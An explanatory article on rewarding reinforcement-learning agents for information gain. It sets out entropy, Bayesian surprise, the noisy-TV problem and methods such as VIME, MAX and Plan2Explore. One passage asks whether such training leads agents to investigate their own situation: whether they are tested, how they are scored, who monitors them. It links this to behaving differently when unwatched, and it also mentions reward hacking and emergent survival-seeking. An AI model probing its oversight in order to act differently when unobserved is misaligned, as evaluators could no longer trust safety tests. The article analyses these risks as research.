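# Rewarding AI agents for information gain: does it train them to investigate their own situation?

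## What does it mean to reward an agent for learning?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts on an environment, gets an observation back, and acts again. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses each action, and its reward is a number that scores what happened. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. During training, the algorithm searches for that policy by trying actions, recording the rewards that follow, and shifting the policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards.

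Designers usually reward an agent for succeeding at a task. A game-playing program receives the game's score, and a robot hand receives a reward when it solves a puzzle cube. This is outcome reward, and it doesn't depend on how much the agent learned along the way. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own learning or experience instead. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the reward must be computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, not from hidden properties of the environment.

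An agent can receive both kinds at once. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, write the mixture as

r = ηₑ rₑ + ηᵢ rᵢ

where rₑ is the external reward, rᵢ the intrinsic one, and the two factors η set their weights. How best to balance them is an open question, they note. In their main experiments they set the external weight to zero, so the agents trained on curiosity alone.

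*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared and grouped 14 of the many intrinsic rewards that researchers have proposed. Some depend on violated expectations, or how badly the agent predicted. Some depend on progress, or how much its predictions improved. Others depend on the amount of learning, or how far the agent's estimates moved, in whichever direction. Novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, are another family. Information gain belongs to the amount-of-learning group and has an exact definition.

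### Measuring what an observation teaches

Take an agent in front of a lever and a lamp. Under hypothesis A, each pull lights the lamp with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, the probability is 0.1. The agent knows both figures but not which hypothesis is true, and it starts by giving each a probability of one half. That starting belief is its prior. After a pull, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the belief that takes the observation into account:

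P(h | o) = P(o | h) P(h) / P(o)

Here h is a hypothesis and o is an observation. If the lamp lights on the first pull, the probability of A rises to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. A 90/10 belief has 0.469 bits, and a certain belief has 0 bits.

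**Surprisal** measures how improbable the agent considered a single observation before seeing it. It is the negative log of the probability the agent gave that observation, −log₂ P(o). The lamp lighting on the first pull has a surprisal of 1 bit because the agent gave it a probability of one half. Entropy is the expected surprisal.

**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution Q lies from another distribution P:

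KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

It is never negative, it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping Q and P generally changes the result.

**Bayesian surprise** applies this to beliefs. It is the KL divergence from prior to posterior, KL(P(h | o) ‖ P(h)), and measures how much one observation changed the agent's beliefs. If the lamp lights on the first pull, the Bayesian surprise is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.531 bits.

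An observation can have high surprisal but zero Bayesian surprise. Suppose the agent were already certain of A. A dark lamp would then have a surprisal of 3.32 bits, since the agent gave it only one chance in ten. Its Bayesian surprise would be zero, because the agent would remain certain of A and so learn nothing from it.

An agent has to choose its action before it sees the result, so a planner needs an average. **Expected information gain** is the Bayesian surprise that an action a should bring, averaged over its possible observations:

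EIG(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) KL(P(h | o, a) ‖ P(h))

On the first pull, the agent's beliefs shift by the same amount whether the lamp lights or stays dark, but in opposite directions, so the average is again 0.531 bits.

This average is the same thing as a mutual information, the standard measure of how much one uncertain quantity tells about another. Writing out the KL divergence gives a double sum over observations and hypotheses, in which each term has the weight P(o | a) P(h | o, a). That product is just the joint probability P(h, o | a). Making the same substitution inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

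EIG(a) = Σ P(h, o | a) log₂ [P(h, o | a) / (P(h) P(o | a))] = I(h ; o | a)

which is the definition of mutual information between hypothesis and observation. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) goes through the same steps and thereafter uses the two names interchangeably. The identity is handy because mutual information is symmetric, so there are two ways to compute it:

I = H(h) − H(h | o) = H(o) − H(o | h)

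The left-hand version is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypothesis. The right-hand version, which is often easier to compute, is the agent's uncertainty about the lamp minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the right hypothesis. On the first pull that is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The 0.469 bits are randomness in the lamp itself, which no number of pulls will remove (aleatoric uncertainty). The other 0.531 bits come from the agent's ignorance, which more data can remove (epistemic uncertainty).

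### Why the reward shrinks

If the first pull lights the lamp, the agent gives A a probability of 0.9 and expects a second light with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The entropy of that forecast is 0.680 bits. Subtracting the 0.469 bits due to the lamp's own randomness leaves an expected information gain of 0.211 bits for the second pull. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

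| Seen so far | Probability of A | Entropy of belief (bits) | Expected gain from the next pull (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| Lit | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Lit, lit | 0.988 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| Lit, dark | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.531 |

In the last row, a dark lamp on the second pull sends the agent back to 50/50, so its uncertainty rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. Yet the Bayesian surprise of that observation is 0.737 bits, far above the 0.096 bits of a second light. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains that an observation always brings information, even when it leaves the observer less certain, and that Bayesian surprise and the reduction in entropy are equal only on average. A reward for Bayesian surprise can therefore differ from a reward for lower entropy on any single step.

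Over a long run of pulls, the agent cannot expect to collect more than 1 bit in total, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. This makes information gain an odd reward from an engineer's point of view. The reward for each pull depends on every pull before it, whereas a game's score gives the same points for the same move whenever it is made. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes this as a technical difficulty, since information gain depends on the data collected so far, which makes the reward non-stationary (it changes as training goes on).

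Whether the reward shrinks also depends on the learner. An ideal Bayesian agent stops changing its beliefs when there is nothing left to learn, but many practical learners keep adjusting to noise. Linke and colleagues tested simple predictors with a fixed step size, which keep adjusting to a random target indefinitely, and predictors that reduce their step size when their errors keep changing sign. They found that rewarding the amount of learning could produce useful behaviour, provided that each predictor adjusted its step size in this way. With a fixed step size, the agent may be rewarded only for adjusting to noise.

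Even with ideal beliefs, maximising an intrinsic reward does not always mean gathering the most evidence. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare policies by whether the record one collects could reproduce what another would have seen. They construct a simple environment in which the best policies for several intrinsic rewards, including some information-gain objectives, are strictly worse by this test than an available alternative. They also prove that, with finitely many hypotheses, each of positive prior probability, the undiscounted sum of information gains increases whenever exploration strictly improves. The lever example meets those conditions. It is much less clear whether a large trained system does, because its designers rarely write down a list of hypotheses.

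### Where the idea came from

The measure began as a tool for human experimenters. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's theory of communication to compare experiments before anyone runs them. He was interested in experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His criterion is still in use. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), for example, starts from the same definition and picks the design that maximises it.

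Nearly forty years later, in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) had a reinforcement learner choose the experiments. Their agent counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used the counts to estimate the environment's transition probabilities. The reward at each step was how far the latest observation shifted those estimates. Storck and colleagues tried three measures of this shift, one of them a KL divergence. None was strictly a Bayesian surprise, since the agent kept point estimates with no prior or posterior over them. But all three shrank as the counts grew, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to seek out whatever still produced a reward.

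The first test world had ten states and ten actions. Nine of the states were fully predictable, but every action in the tenth led to a random state, so nearly everything worth measuring was there. After 4,096 steps, the version of the curious agent with an entropy-based reward had a model error of 10.57, against 2.74 for an agent that acted at random, because the curious agent first had to discover where it could learn. By 262,144 steps, its error was 0.35, against 1.07 for the random agent. In a world of a hundred states, the curious agent needed about 26 million steps to come close to a full model, while random exploration needed about 1.6 billion. These are toy worlds with a single interesting spot, which is the case that suits the method best. Still, the agent learned to go where it knew least, without any task reward.

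The term "Bayesian surprise" comes from work on people. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi proposed the KL divergence between posterior and prior as a general definition of surprise, and tested it by tracking the eyes of eight volunteers as they watched video clips. About 72% of their gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise under the model. Itti and Baldi point out that a light that keeps blinking on a still background will continue to trigger a detector of unusual events, but will surprise a Bayesian observer only briefly.

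### Information as an end and as a means

Lindley's phrase about knowledge and decisions points to two reasons an agent may seek information. It may seek information as an end, because it is rewarded for gaining it, or as a means, because knowing will help it get something else. Both look like curiosity from the outside.

Decision theory has a measure for the second case. The **value of information** is how much an observation raises the reward that the agent can expect from its later choices. If u(c, h) is the payoff of choice c when hypothesis h is true, then

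VOI = Σₒ P(o) max_c E[u(c, h) | o] − max_c E[u(c, h)]

The first term is what the agent expects if it looks before it chooses, and the second what it expects if it chooses blind.

Suppose the agent by the lever must eventually name A or B, once, and earns 1 point if it is right. With no pulls, it expects 0.5 points. After one pull, it names whichever hypothesis the lamp favoured and expects 0.9, so the first pull raises its expected payoff by 0.4 points. Now suppose the lamp lit and the agent pulls again. If the lamp lights again, the agent names A. If the lamp stays dark, the agent is back at 50/50 and naming A is as good as naming B. It can therefore name A in both cases, so the second pull leaves its expected payoff at exactly 0.9, even though it provides an expected 0.211 bits of information.

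Two further pulls together would raise the expected payoff slightly, to 0.972, because two dark lamps in a row would change the agent's answer. But if each pull deducts 0.1 points, an agent rewarded for points will pull once and stop, since even certainty could add no more than 0.1. An agent rewarded for bits has a reason to continue, and how long it does so depends on how its reward weighs bits against lost points. If nobody ever asks for A or B, the first agent gains nothing from pulling, while the second is still rewarded for the same number of bits.

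An observation that doesn't change an agent's beliefs cannot improve its choices, so value of information requires information gain. But many observations change beliefs without improving any choice. Storck and colleagues warned of the practical risk in 1995, writing that one can always design an environment in which curiosity "may kill the cat", or at least get in the way of the task.

The distinction between seeking information as an end and as a means is less sharp in the mathematics than in the motive. *Optimal experimental design* recounts how the statistician José Bernardo later fitted Lindley's measure into decision theory. He treated reporting a probability distribution as a decision, with a payoff equal to the logarithm of the probability the report assigned to the truth. With that payoff, the value of information equals the expected information gain. We can therefore always describe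 a curious agent as one whose task is to hold accurate beliefs. It differs from an ordinary agent in that relevant questions remain as long as any uncertainty does.

For a lamp, the difference is a few wasted pulls. It matters more when the uncertain fact concerns the agent. Own-situation information is any fact about the agent's circumstances, such as whether the present episode is a test or real use, how the agent is scored, who monitors it, and what could stop or change it. An agent can behave well under observation and differently elsewhere only if it can tell when someone is watching. If it does so, a safety test measures only its behaviour under observation. An agent that learns it is in a test might carry on exactly as before, but evaluators would still rather not train agents to seek the knowledge that makes this kind of deception possible.

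An agent that values information only as a means has a reason to investigate its own situation only where the answer would change what it does and so raise its reward. An agent rewarded for information gain itself has a reason to investigate even when the answer would change nothing it does. If its hypotheses cover its overseers, a bit of information about them earns as much reward as a bit about a lamp in its environment. The agent can later use what it learned for any other goal that training has given it. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether training on information gain in fact produces policies that investigate the agent's own situation, or only policies that investigate the objects designers put in front of it.

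## How does information gain differ from novelty and surprise?

An agent can look curious without being rewarded for information gain. Calculating information gain exactly requires a posterior over everything the agent is unsure of, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network, so researchers have tried many simpler rewards. Most of them reward the agent for encountering something new or for predicting badly. Such agents behave much like information-seeking agents in predictable environments but can behave very differently in noisy ones.

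### Counting visits and measuring errors

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state s:

r = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first did. An agent that sees through a camera almost never meets exactly the same image twice, and its counts would never rise. Pseudo-count methods get round this, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, by replacing the table of counts with a density model, which estimates how common such observations have been.

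Prediction error needs a model f that forecasts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

With raw images, prediction error includes every irrelevant pixel. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a remedy that Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017. They train a network φ to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The features that help with this prediction tend to describe things the agent can affect, and the reward is the error in predicting those features, ‖φ̂(s, a) − φ(s′)‖². But φ may miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

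Random network distillation (RND), also from 2018, trains a network ĝ to copy the output of another network g, whose random weights never change, on the states the agent visits. The reward is the copying error, ‖g(s′) − ĝ(s′)‖², which involves no forecasting. The error is low where ĝ has been trained and high elsewhere, so RND works like a soft visit count.

Finally, the agent can receive the surprisal, −log p(s′ | s, a), as its reward. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal is the squared prediction error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Burda and colleagues used this fixed-width version, so results about prediction error usually carry over to surprisal.

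### Two kinds of uncertainty in one forecast

An agent's expected surprisal is the entropy of its forecast, H(o), and the mutual-information identity from the lever example splits it into two parts:

H(o) = I(h ; o) + H(o | h)

I(h ; o) is the epistemic part and H(o | h) is the aleatoric part. A reward for surprisal includes both parts, while a reward for information gain includes only the epistemic part. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses the same subtraction to define its exploration bonus.

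A similar split holds after a single observation. Bayesian surprise equals the surprisal of the observation minus the surprisal it would still have, on average, under the updated beliefs:

KL(P(h | o) ‖ P(h)) = −log P(o) − Σ P(h | o) [−log P(o | h)]

The lamp lighting on the first pull has a surprisal of 1 bit. Averaged over the updated beliefs, the surprisal of a lit lamp is 0.469 bits. Subtracting this from 1 bit gives a Bayesian surprise of 0.531 bits.

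The example can be extended with a screen beside the lever that shows the result of a new coin flip each time the agent looks. The agent knows that the coin is fair. The table compares three rewards, assuming that by the hundredth pull the agent is practically certain which hypothesis about the lever is true.

| Reward | Lever, first pull | Screen, first look | Lever, hundredth pull | Screen, hundredth look |
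|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprisal (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.531 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Count bonus, 1/√N | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At first, the expected surprisal is 1 bit for both the lever and the screen. After one pull, it drops to 0.680 bits for the lever but stays at 1 bit for the screen. An agent that always picks the option with the higher expected surprisal will pull the lever at most once and then watch the screen's coin flips forever, at most 90% sure how the lever works.

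The screen's expected information gain is zero because the agent already knows that the coin is fair. If the agent instead considered every bias equally likely, the expected gain would be 0.279 bits for the first look and 0.197 bits for the second. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it would be about 0.007 bits for the next look. So an information-seeking agent may watch the screen for a while, and it is right to do so because it is learning the odds.

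### The noisy TV

This failure is called the "noisy TV problem", after a thought experiment about a curious agent that finds a television showing static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a curiosity reward. He soon proposed rewarding the fall in error instead.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with one point of task reward for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents with an added prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time, while agents with only the task reward never found it. Burda and colleagues then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after a long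 run. Pathak's features did not prevent this, because the agent's own action changed the picture, so the picture counted as something the agent could affect.

The same researchers had not seen the problem in video games. In 75% of 48 Atari games, agents trained only on prediction error in Pathak's features scored higher than random play. The agents also learned to avoid dying, although Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-game signal and gave no reward for survival. Dying sent the agent back to the start, which it could already predict well. This is a modest result about simple games, but it shows that a curiosity reward can produce self-preservation as a by-product.

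Burda and colleagues add that the trap doesn't require true randomness, because a weak model or a partial view of the environment also leaves errors that never go away. For example, a pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, but a model that can't work out its rule can't predict its output any better than a coin flip. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the resulting behaviour as reward hacking, since the agent collects curiosity reward by watching TV but learns nothing that would help it choose better.

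Researchers have since found partial remedies, most of which estimate the noise and subtract it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still called robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem, because many methods need a great deal of data to detect noise. Their own method has a second network predict how large the model's error was before its latest update, and rewards the agent when the current error is smaller than that prediction. They report that it explored more of a 3D maze than rival methods and scored higher in Atari games. They also call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but they prove something somewhat weaker. Under simple Gaussian noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and the two reach zero together.

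*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) provides an unusually clean comparison. Its test world is a 30 × 30 grid where each cell shows a 200-pixel image. Each cell in the left half always shows the same image, while cells in the right half show fresh random noise at every visit. The agent's model learns to predict the image from the cell's position. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs.

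| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of late steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND applied to the image | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND applied to the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus a learned noise estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
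| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

An error of 7.11 is no better than that of an untrained model, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing. The two RND rows differ only in the networks' input. The RND agent stayed in the noisy half when the networks received the noisy image, because every visit gave them a new input. Its reward faded when they received its position instead, because returning to a cell repeated the same input. Noise therefore traps a novelty-seeking agent only where each noisy frame looks new to it.

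The visit-count agent escaped the trap but ended with a poor model. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the agent dividing its time between cells it could learn and cells it couldn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random agent spent less time on the learnable cells and finished with less than half the error. The order of visits may matter too, since the model trained once on each image as it arrived and didn't store old ones.

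The best learned method subtracts an estimate of irreducible error from the current error. This resembles information gain, which subtracts H(o | h) from H(o), but it isn't the same quantity. Bhaskara and Wang deliberately left out Bayesian and ensemble methods, so their grid supports subtracting irreducible error but doesn't test information gain itself.

Noise harms an RND agent's performance less when it has only a few possible values. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a small maze had an extra random number between 0 and 11 that changed at every step. An RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a goal state, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent. An RND agent soon becomes familiar with a dozen random values. *BAMDP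 Shaping* describes the harder case of a TV that shows an endless series of new images.

### Where the differences disappear

Without noise, surprisal and information gain are largely the same. Suppose the lamp always lights under hypothesis A and never under B. Then H(o | h) is zero, and the first pull has an expected surprisal of 1 bit and an expected information gain of 1 bit. The two also agree for each single observation, because every hypothesis that survives it had predicted it with certainty, so there is nothing to subtract from the surprisal. Bhaskara and Wang similarly point out that the noise level is zero in a deterministic world, so raw prediction error is a fair measure of what remains to be learned. This assumes that the model can eventually predict everything, which a limited network may be unable to do.

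Surprisal can still be a decent guide to information gain if the noise is the same everywhere, because adding a constant 0.469 bits to every option would not change which one ranks highest. Caron and colleagues show this on a small regression problem. With uniform noise, the entropy of the model's forecast was high in about the same places as the information gain. When they made the middle region noisier, where the model already had ample data, the entropy peaked there but the information gain stayed low.

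Visit counts are also closely related to information gain. According to Caron and colleagues, Bellemare and colleagues (2016) interpreted counts and pseudo-counts as the information gain of an agent that learns how often each observation occurs. For the coin of unknown bias, information gain falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n looks, so the number of looks almost determines how much is left to learn. A count bonus and an information-gain bonus can therefore send the agent to the same places, even if they decline at different speeds.

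The connection is weaker when one observation teaches the agent about many situations. If a hundred doors all open the same way, a model that recognises the pattern has little to learn from the hundredth. A visit count treats each door as new. Caron and colleagues derive a rate for the decline of information gain in one such setting, where the agent learns a smooth function of its state and action. After n observations the rate is

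n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the function is. More dimensions or a rougher function make the reward last longer, whereas a count bonus falls as 1/√N whatever the agent is learning.

They also prove that the information-gain reward eventually tends to zero, provided that the agent's prior does not rule out the true dynamics and some technical conditions hold. The agent's total reward then converges to the task reward alone. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a noisy world. A large neural network may not meet the condition on the prior, because it may have no setting of its weights that matches its environment exactly.

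### Comparing the rewards in simulation

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) tested six rewards on otherwise identical agents. It used generated mazes of 100 states, with several rooms linked by corridors. Some mazes had a "sink" room that was easy to end up in, some had a "source" room with exits to distant places, and some had a room where actions led to random neighbours. Each agent kept a table of estimated transition probabilities and used it to plan. Information gain was defined as the KL divergence between the agent's forecasts before and after an update, which is closely related to Bayesian surprise.

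On average across 135 variants of these mazes, information gain did best at discovering every state and building an accurate model, while novelty did best at spreading visits evenly. Results varied widely between mazes. When Gruaz and colleagues arranged the states in a line, with many paths leading back to a sink, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states. It was one of the worst when they arranged the states as a branching tree, because the agent followed one branch towards new states and left other actions untried. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures.

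While a randomly acting agent was still learning a maze, the rewards for surprisal and information gain rose and fell together, with a correlation of at least 0.87. But agents that pursued these rewards behaved differently once they knew the maze. The surprisal-seeking agent spent much of its time in the random room, while the information-seeking agent drifted towards random behaviour everywhere, since no action could teach it anything more. Someone who looked only at the early rewards could easily mistake one objective for the other.

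Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, added danger and a third kind of reward. **Empowerment** measures how much control an agent has over what happens next:

E(s) = max I(s′ ; a | s)

where the maximum is over ways of choosing the action a. A state with four actions that reliably lead to four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits. A state in which actions make no difference has none, however random the results.

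Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world contained lava, which ended the episode, and slippery ice, which moved the agent unpredictably. In the first simulation, agents with a simple table of transitions explored for 10,000 steps, and each run was repeated five times. The information-seeking agent discovered the most states but often slid into lava while testing the ice. The empowerment-seeking agent stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards together gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. Some of the testing was justified, since an agent needs many slips to estimate the odds of each outcome, but information gain doesn't account for the danger of learning this way.

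The second simulation used Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed description of the world from images. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it on curiosity alone in four types of grid, then tested it on new layouts with a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked well in the predictable grids, and empowerment worked better in the random ones. In a harmless grid with randomly moving walls, the information-seeking agent fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal.

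Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty in practice. The formula they used for Dreamer suggests a more specific explanation, because it compares the agent's belief about the current state before and after it sees the image, not its beliefs about how the world works. Before each look at the coin-flip screen, the agent gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and afterwards it is certain which one the screen shows. The KL divergence is therefore 1 bit at every look, the same as surprisal, even though the agent learns only what the screen shows now and nothing about the coin. So the result is good evidence that rewards called "information gain" can favor noise, but weak evidence about information gain over hypotheses.

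### What each reward leads an agent to seek

An agent with a novelty bonus seeks places it has rarely been, and what counts as new depends on how it represents the world. The novelty-seeking Dreamer agent of Mantiuk and colleagues explored little because its learned representation kept changing, which made familiar scenes seem new. An agent rewarded for surprisal or prediction error seeks events that its model cannot predict, and noise produces these endlessly. An agent rewarded for information gain seeks observations that would resolve uncertainty in its model.

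Suppose each of these agents finds a file that explains how its work is scored. The novelty-seeking agent has a reason to open it once, as it would any unopened file. The surprisal-seeking agent has a reason to read it while the text is hard to predict, but it would get more reward from a file of random digits. The information-seeking agent has a reason to open it if its hypotheses cover how its work is scored and it is unsure which of them is right. If its model can't represent the question of how its work is scored, reading the file produces no information gain on that question, even if the file answers it clearly.

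## How are agents trained on information gain in practice?

The agent at the lever had only two hypotheses, so it could update their probabilities with one line of arithmetic. When an agent uses a neural network to predict what will happen next, every possible setting of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is a separate hypothesis, and the denominator in Bayes' rule becomes an integral over all of them. Even if each weight in a small network with 7,000 weights could have only two values, the agent would have to update the probabilities of 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses after every step.

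Researchers always approximate the agent's beliefs, the information gain or both, and each approximation slightly changes what earns a reward. Some methods compute Bayesian surprise after a transition (a state, an action and the state that followed), while others compute expected information gain beforehand, from the model's forecasts alone.

### A distribution over weights

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, gave their agent a Bayesian neural network. It stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight instead of a single number, so each weight has a bell curve of plausible values. The whole set of curves is q(θ; φ), where θ stands for the weights and φ for the list of means and standard deviations. The network takes the current state and action and predicts the next state. Training adjusts φ to maximise

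E[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ))

where the average is over weights drawn from q. The left-hand term is high when plausible weights predict the recorded data D well, and the right-hand term penalises beliefs that move far from the prior p(θ). This technique, variational inference, replaces an impossible integral with an ordinary optimisation problem.

The agent's reward is then

r′ = r + η KL(q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ))

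where r is the task reward, φ describes the current beliefs, and φ′ describes what they would become after one optimisation step on the latest transition. The divergence is easy to calculate for bell curves. If a weight's mean moves by Δ and its standard deviation σ stays the same, that weight contributes Δ²/(2σ²). A shift of one standard deviation is worth 0.72 bits. The same shift in a weight that is ten times as uncertain is worth a hundredth of that, so the reward is largest when a transition contradicts something the model was confident about.

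VIME also divides each divergence by the typical value from recent episodes. If the model learns half as much from every transition as before, the typical value halves too, and the reward stays the same. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this scaling is harmless because the divergences stop varying once the model has learned everything.

VIME was tested on three simulated control tasks that gave a reward only at a distant goal, such as getting a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goals, and agents with a prediction-error bonus also did badly. With VIME, the same learning algorithm reached the goal in most cases. In separate tasks with more frequent rewards, adding random noise to the reward didn't help, so the benefit did not come merely from disturbing the reward. When the weight on the information-gain bonus (η) was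 too high, the agent explored at the expense of the task.

The main drawback is speed. Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019) point out in *VASE* that every reward needs a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network. Their alternative computes the reward without updating the agent's beliefs. It starts from the surprisal of the observation under each plausible model, averaged over the agent's current beliefs. They prove that this average equals ordinary surprisal plus a Bayesian surprise with the two distributions swapped. For the first lit lamp, that is 1 + 0.737 = 1.737 bits. This saves computation, but it brings surprisal back into the reward, so the agent is again attracted to noise. Xu and colleagues also subtract the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the weights, but that entropy is the same for every transition between updates, so subtracting it doesn't help distinguish noisy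 transitions from informative ones.

### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several ordinary networks and look at where their forecasts differ. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, train each network on a different subset of the agent's experience and treat the set, or ensemble, as a sample from its beliefs. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution pᵢ over the next state. Their method, MAX, assigns every state and action the score

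u(s, a) = H((1/N) Σ pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

This is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. It is H(o) − H(o | h) again, with N networks in place of all possible hypotheses. Statisticians call it the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use a simpler measure in their agent, Plan2Explore. Each network outputs only its best guess μᵢ, and the reward is the variance of the guesses:

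D(s, a) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is their average. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, which appeared in 2019, had already used this kind of reward, without planning ahead. The table applies both formulas to four networks that forecast the lamp from the lever example or the coin-flip screen beside it.

| Forecasts of a lit lamp (or of heads) | Entropy of average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | MAX score (bits) | Variance |
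|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.213 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 | 0.160 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (coin) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

Four networks that have learned the odds of a fair coin make the same prediction, so the noisy screen earns no reward. Here the variance of their predictions follows the MAX score, but the two can differ. Sekar and colleagues derive the variance from information gain by assuming that every forecast has the same fixed spread. They say that where the real noise varies, the reward measures only what the agent can learn about the average outcome, so the agent earns nothing for learning how widely the outcomes vary.

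The agent can compute either formula before seeing the outcome of an action, so it can use them to plan. MAX builds a simulated world in which a randomly chosen network predicts each step and the score is the disagreement among the networks. It works out a policy for that world, starting from the agent's current state, then acts in the real environment, retrains the networks and plans again. This requires training and running N networks and repeatedly solving new planning problems.

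Shyam and colleagues tested MAX on a chain of 50 states in which the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped in about half of them. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two standard exploration methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. This comparison somewhat favors MAX, because the other agents were also pursuing the task reward, which included a small decoy near the start. A fairer test used a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, where one of the other agents had the same disagreement reward but learned from past experience instead of planning. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, by which point the agents that didn't plan were only about halfway.

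Plan2Explore does something similar from camera images. A world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how that list changes. Five small networks predict the features of the next image, and the exploring policy practises on sequences imagined by the world model to find places where the networks disagree. The extra networks add little computation, though the world model takes a lot regardless. The agent explores without any task reward. When the researchers later specify a task, a new policy learns it inside the world model, with no further practice in the environment. On 20 simulated control tasks, Sekar and colleagues report better results than earlier exploration methods that used no reward, and nearly the performance of Dreamer, an agent trained with the task reward from the start. They ran each experiment with only three random seeds.

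### A shift in a latent variable

Mazzaglia and colleagues avoid both the distribution over weights and the ensemble. Their model describes the next state with a latent variable z, a set of numbers that it infers instead of observing directly. One network guesses z from the current state and action, and a second also sees the next state s′. The reward is the distance between the two guesses:

r = KL(q(z | s, a, s′) ‖ p(z | s, a))

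Computing this reward takes a pass through two networks and no trial update of the model. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested the method in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, by dividing the possible states into 100 bins and training agents with curiosity as their only reward. Averaged over eight runs, their agent visited about 73% of the bins, compared with about 60% for ensemble disagreement, 49% for VIME and 17% for random actions. In Mountain Car, an easier task where a car must escape a valley, all three curiosity methods reached around 90%.

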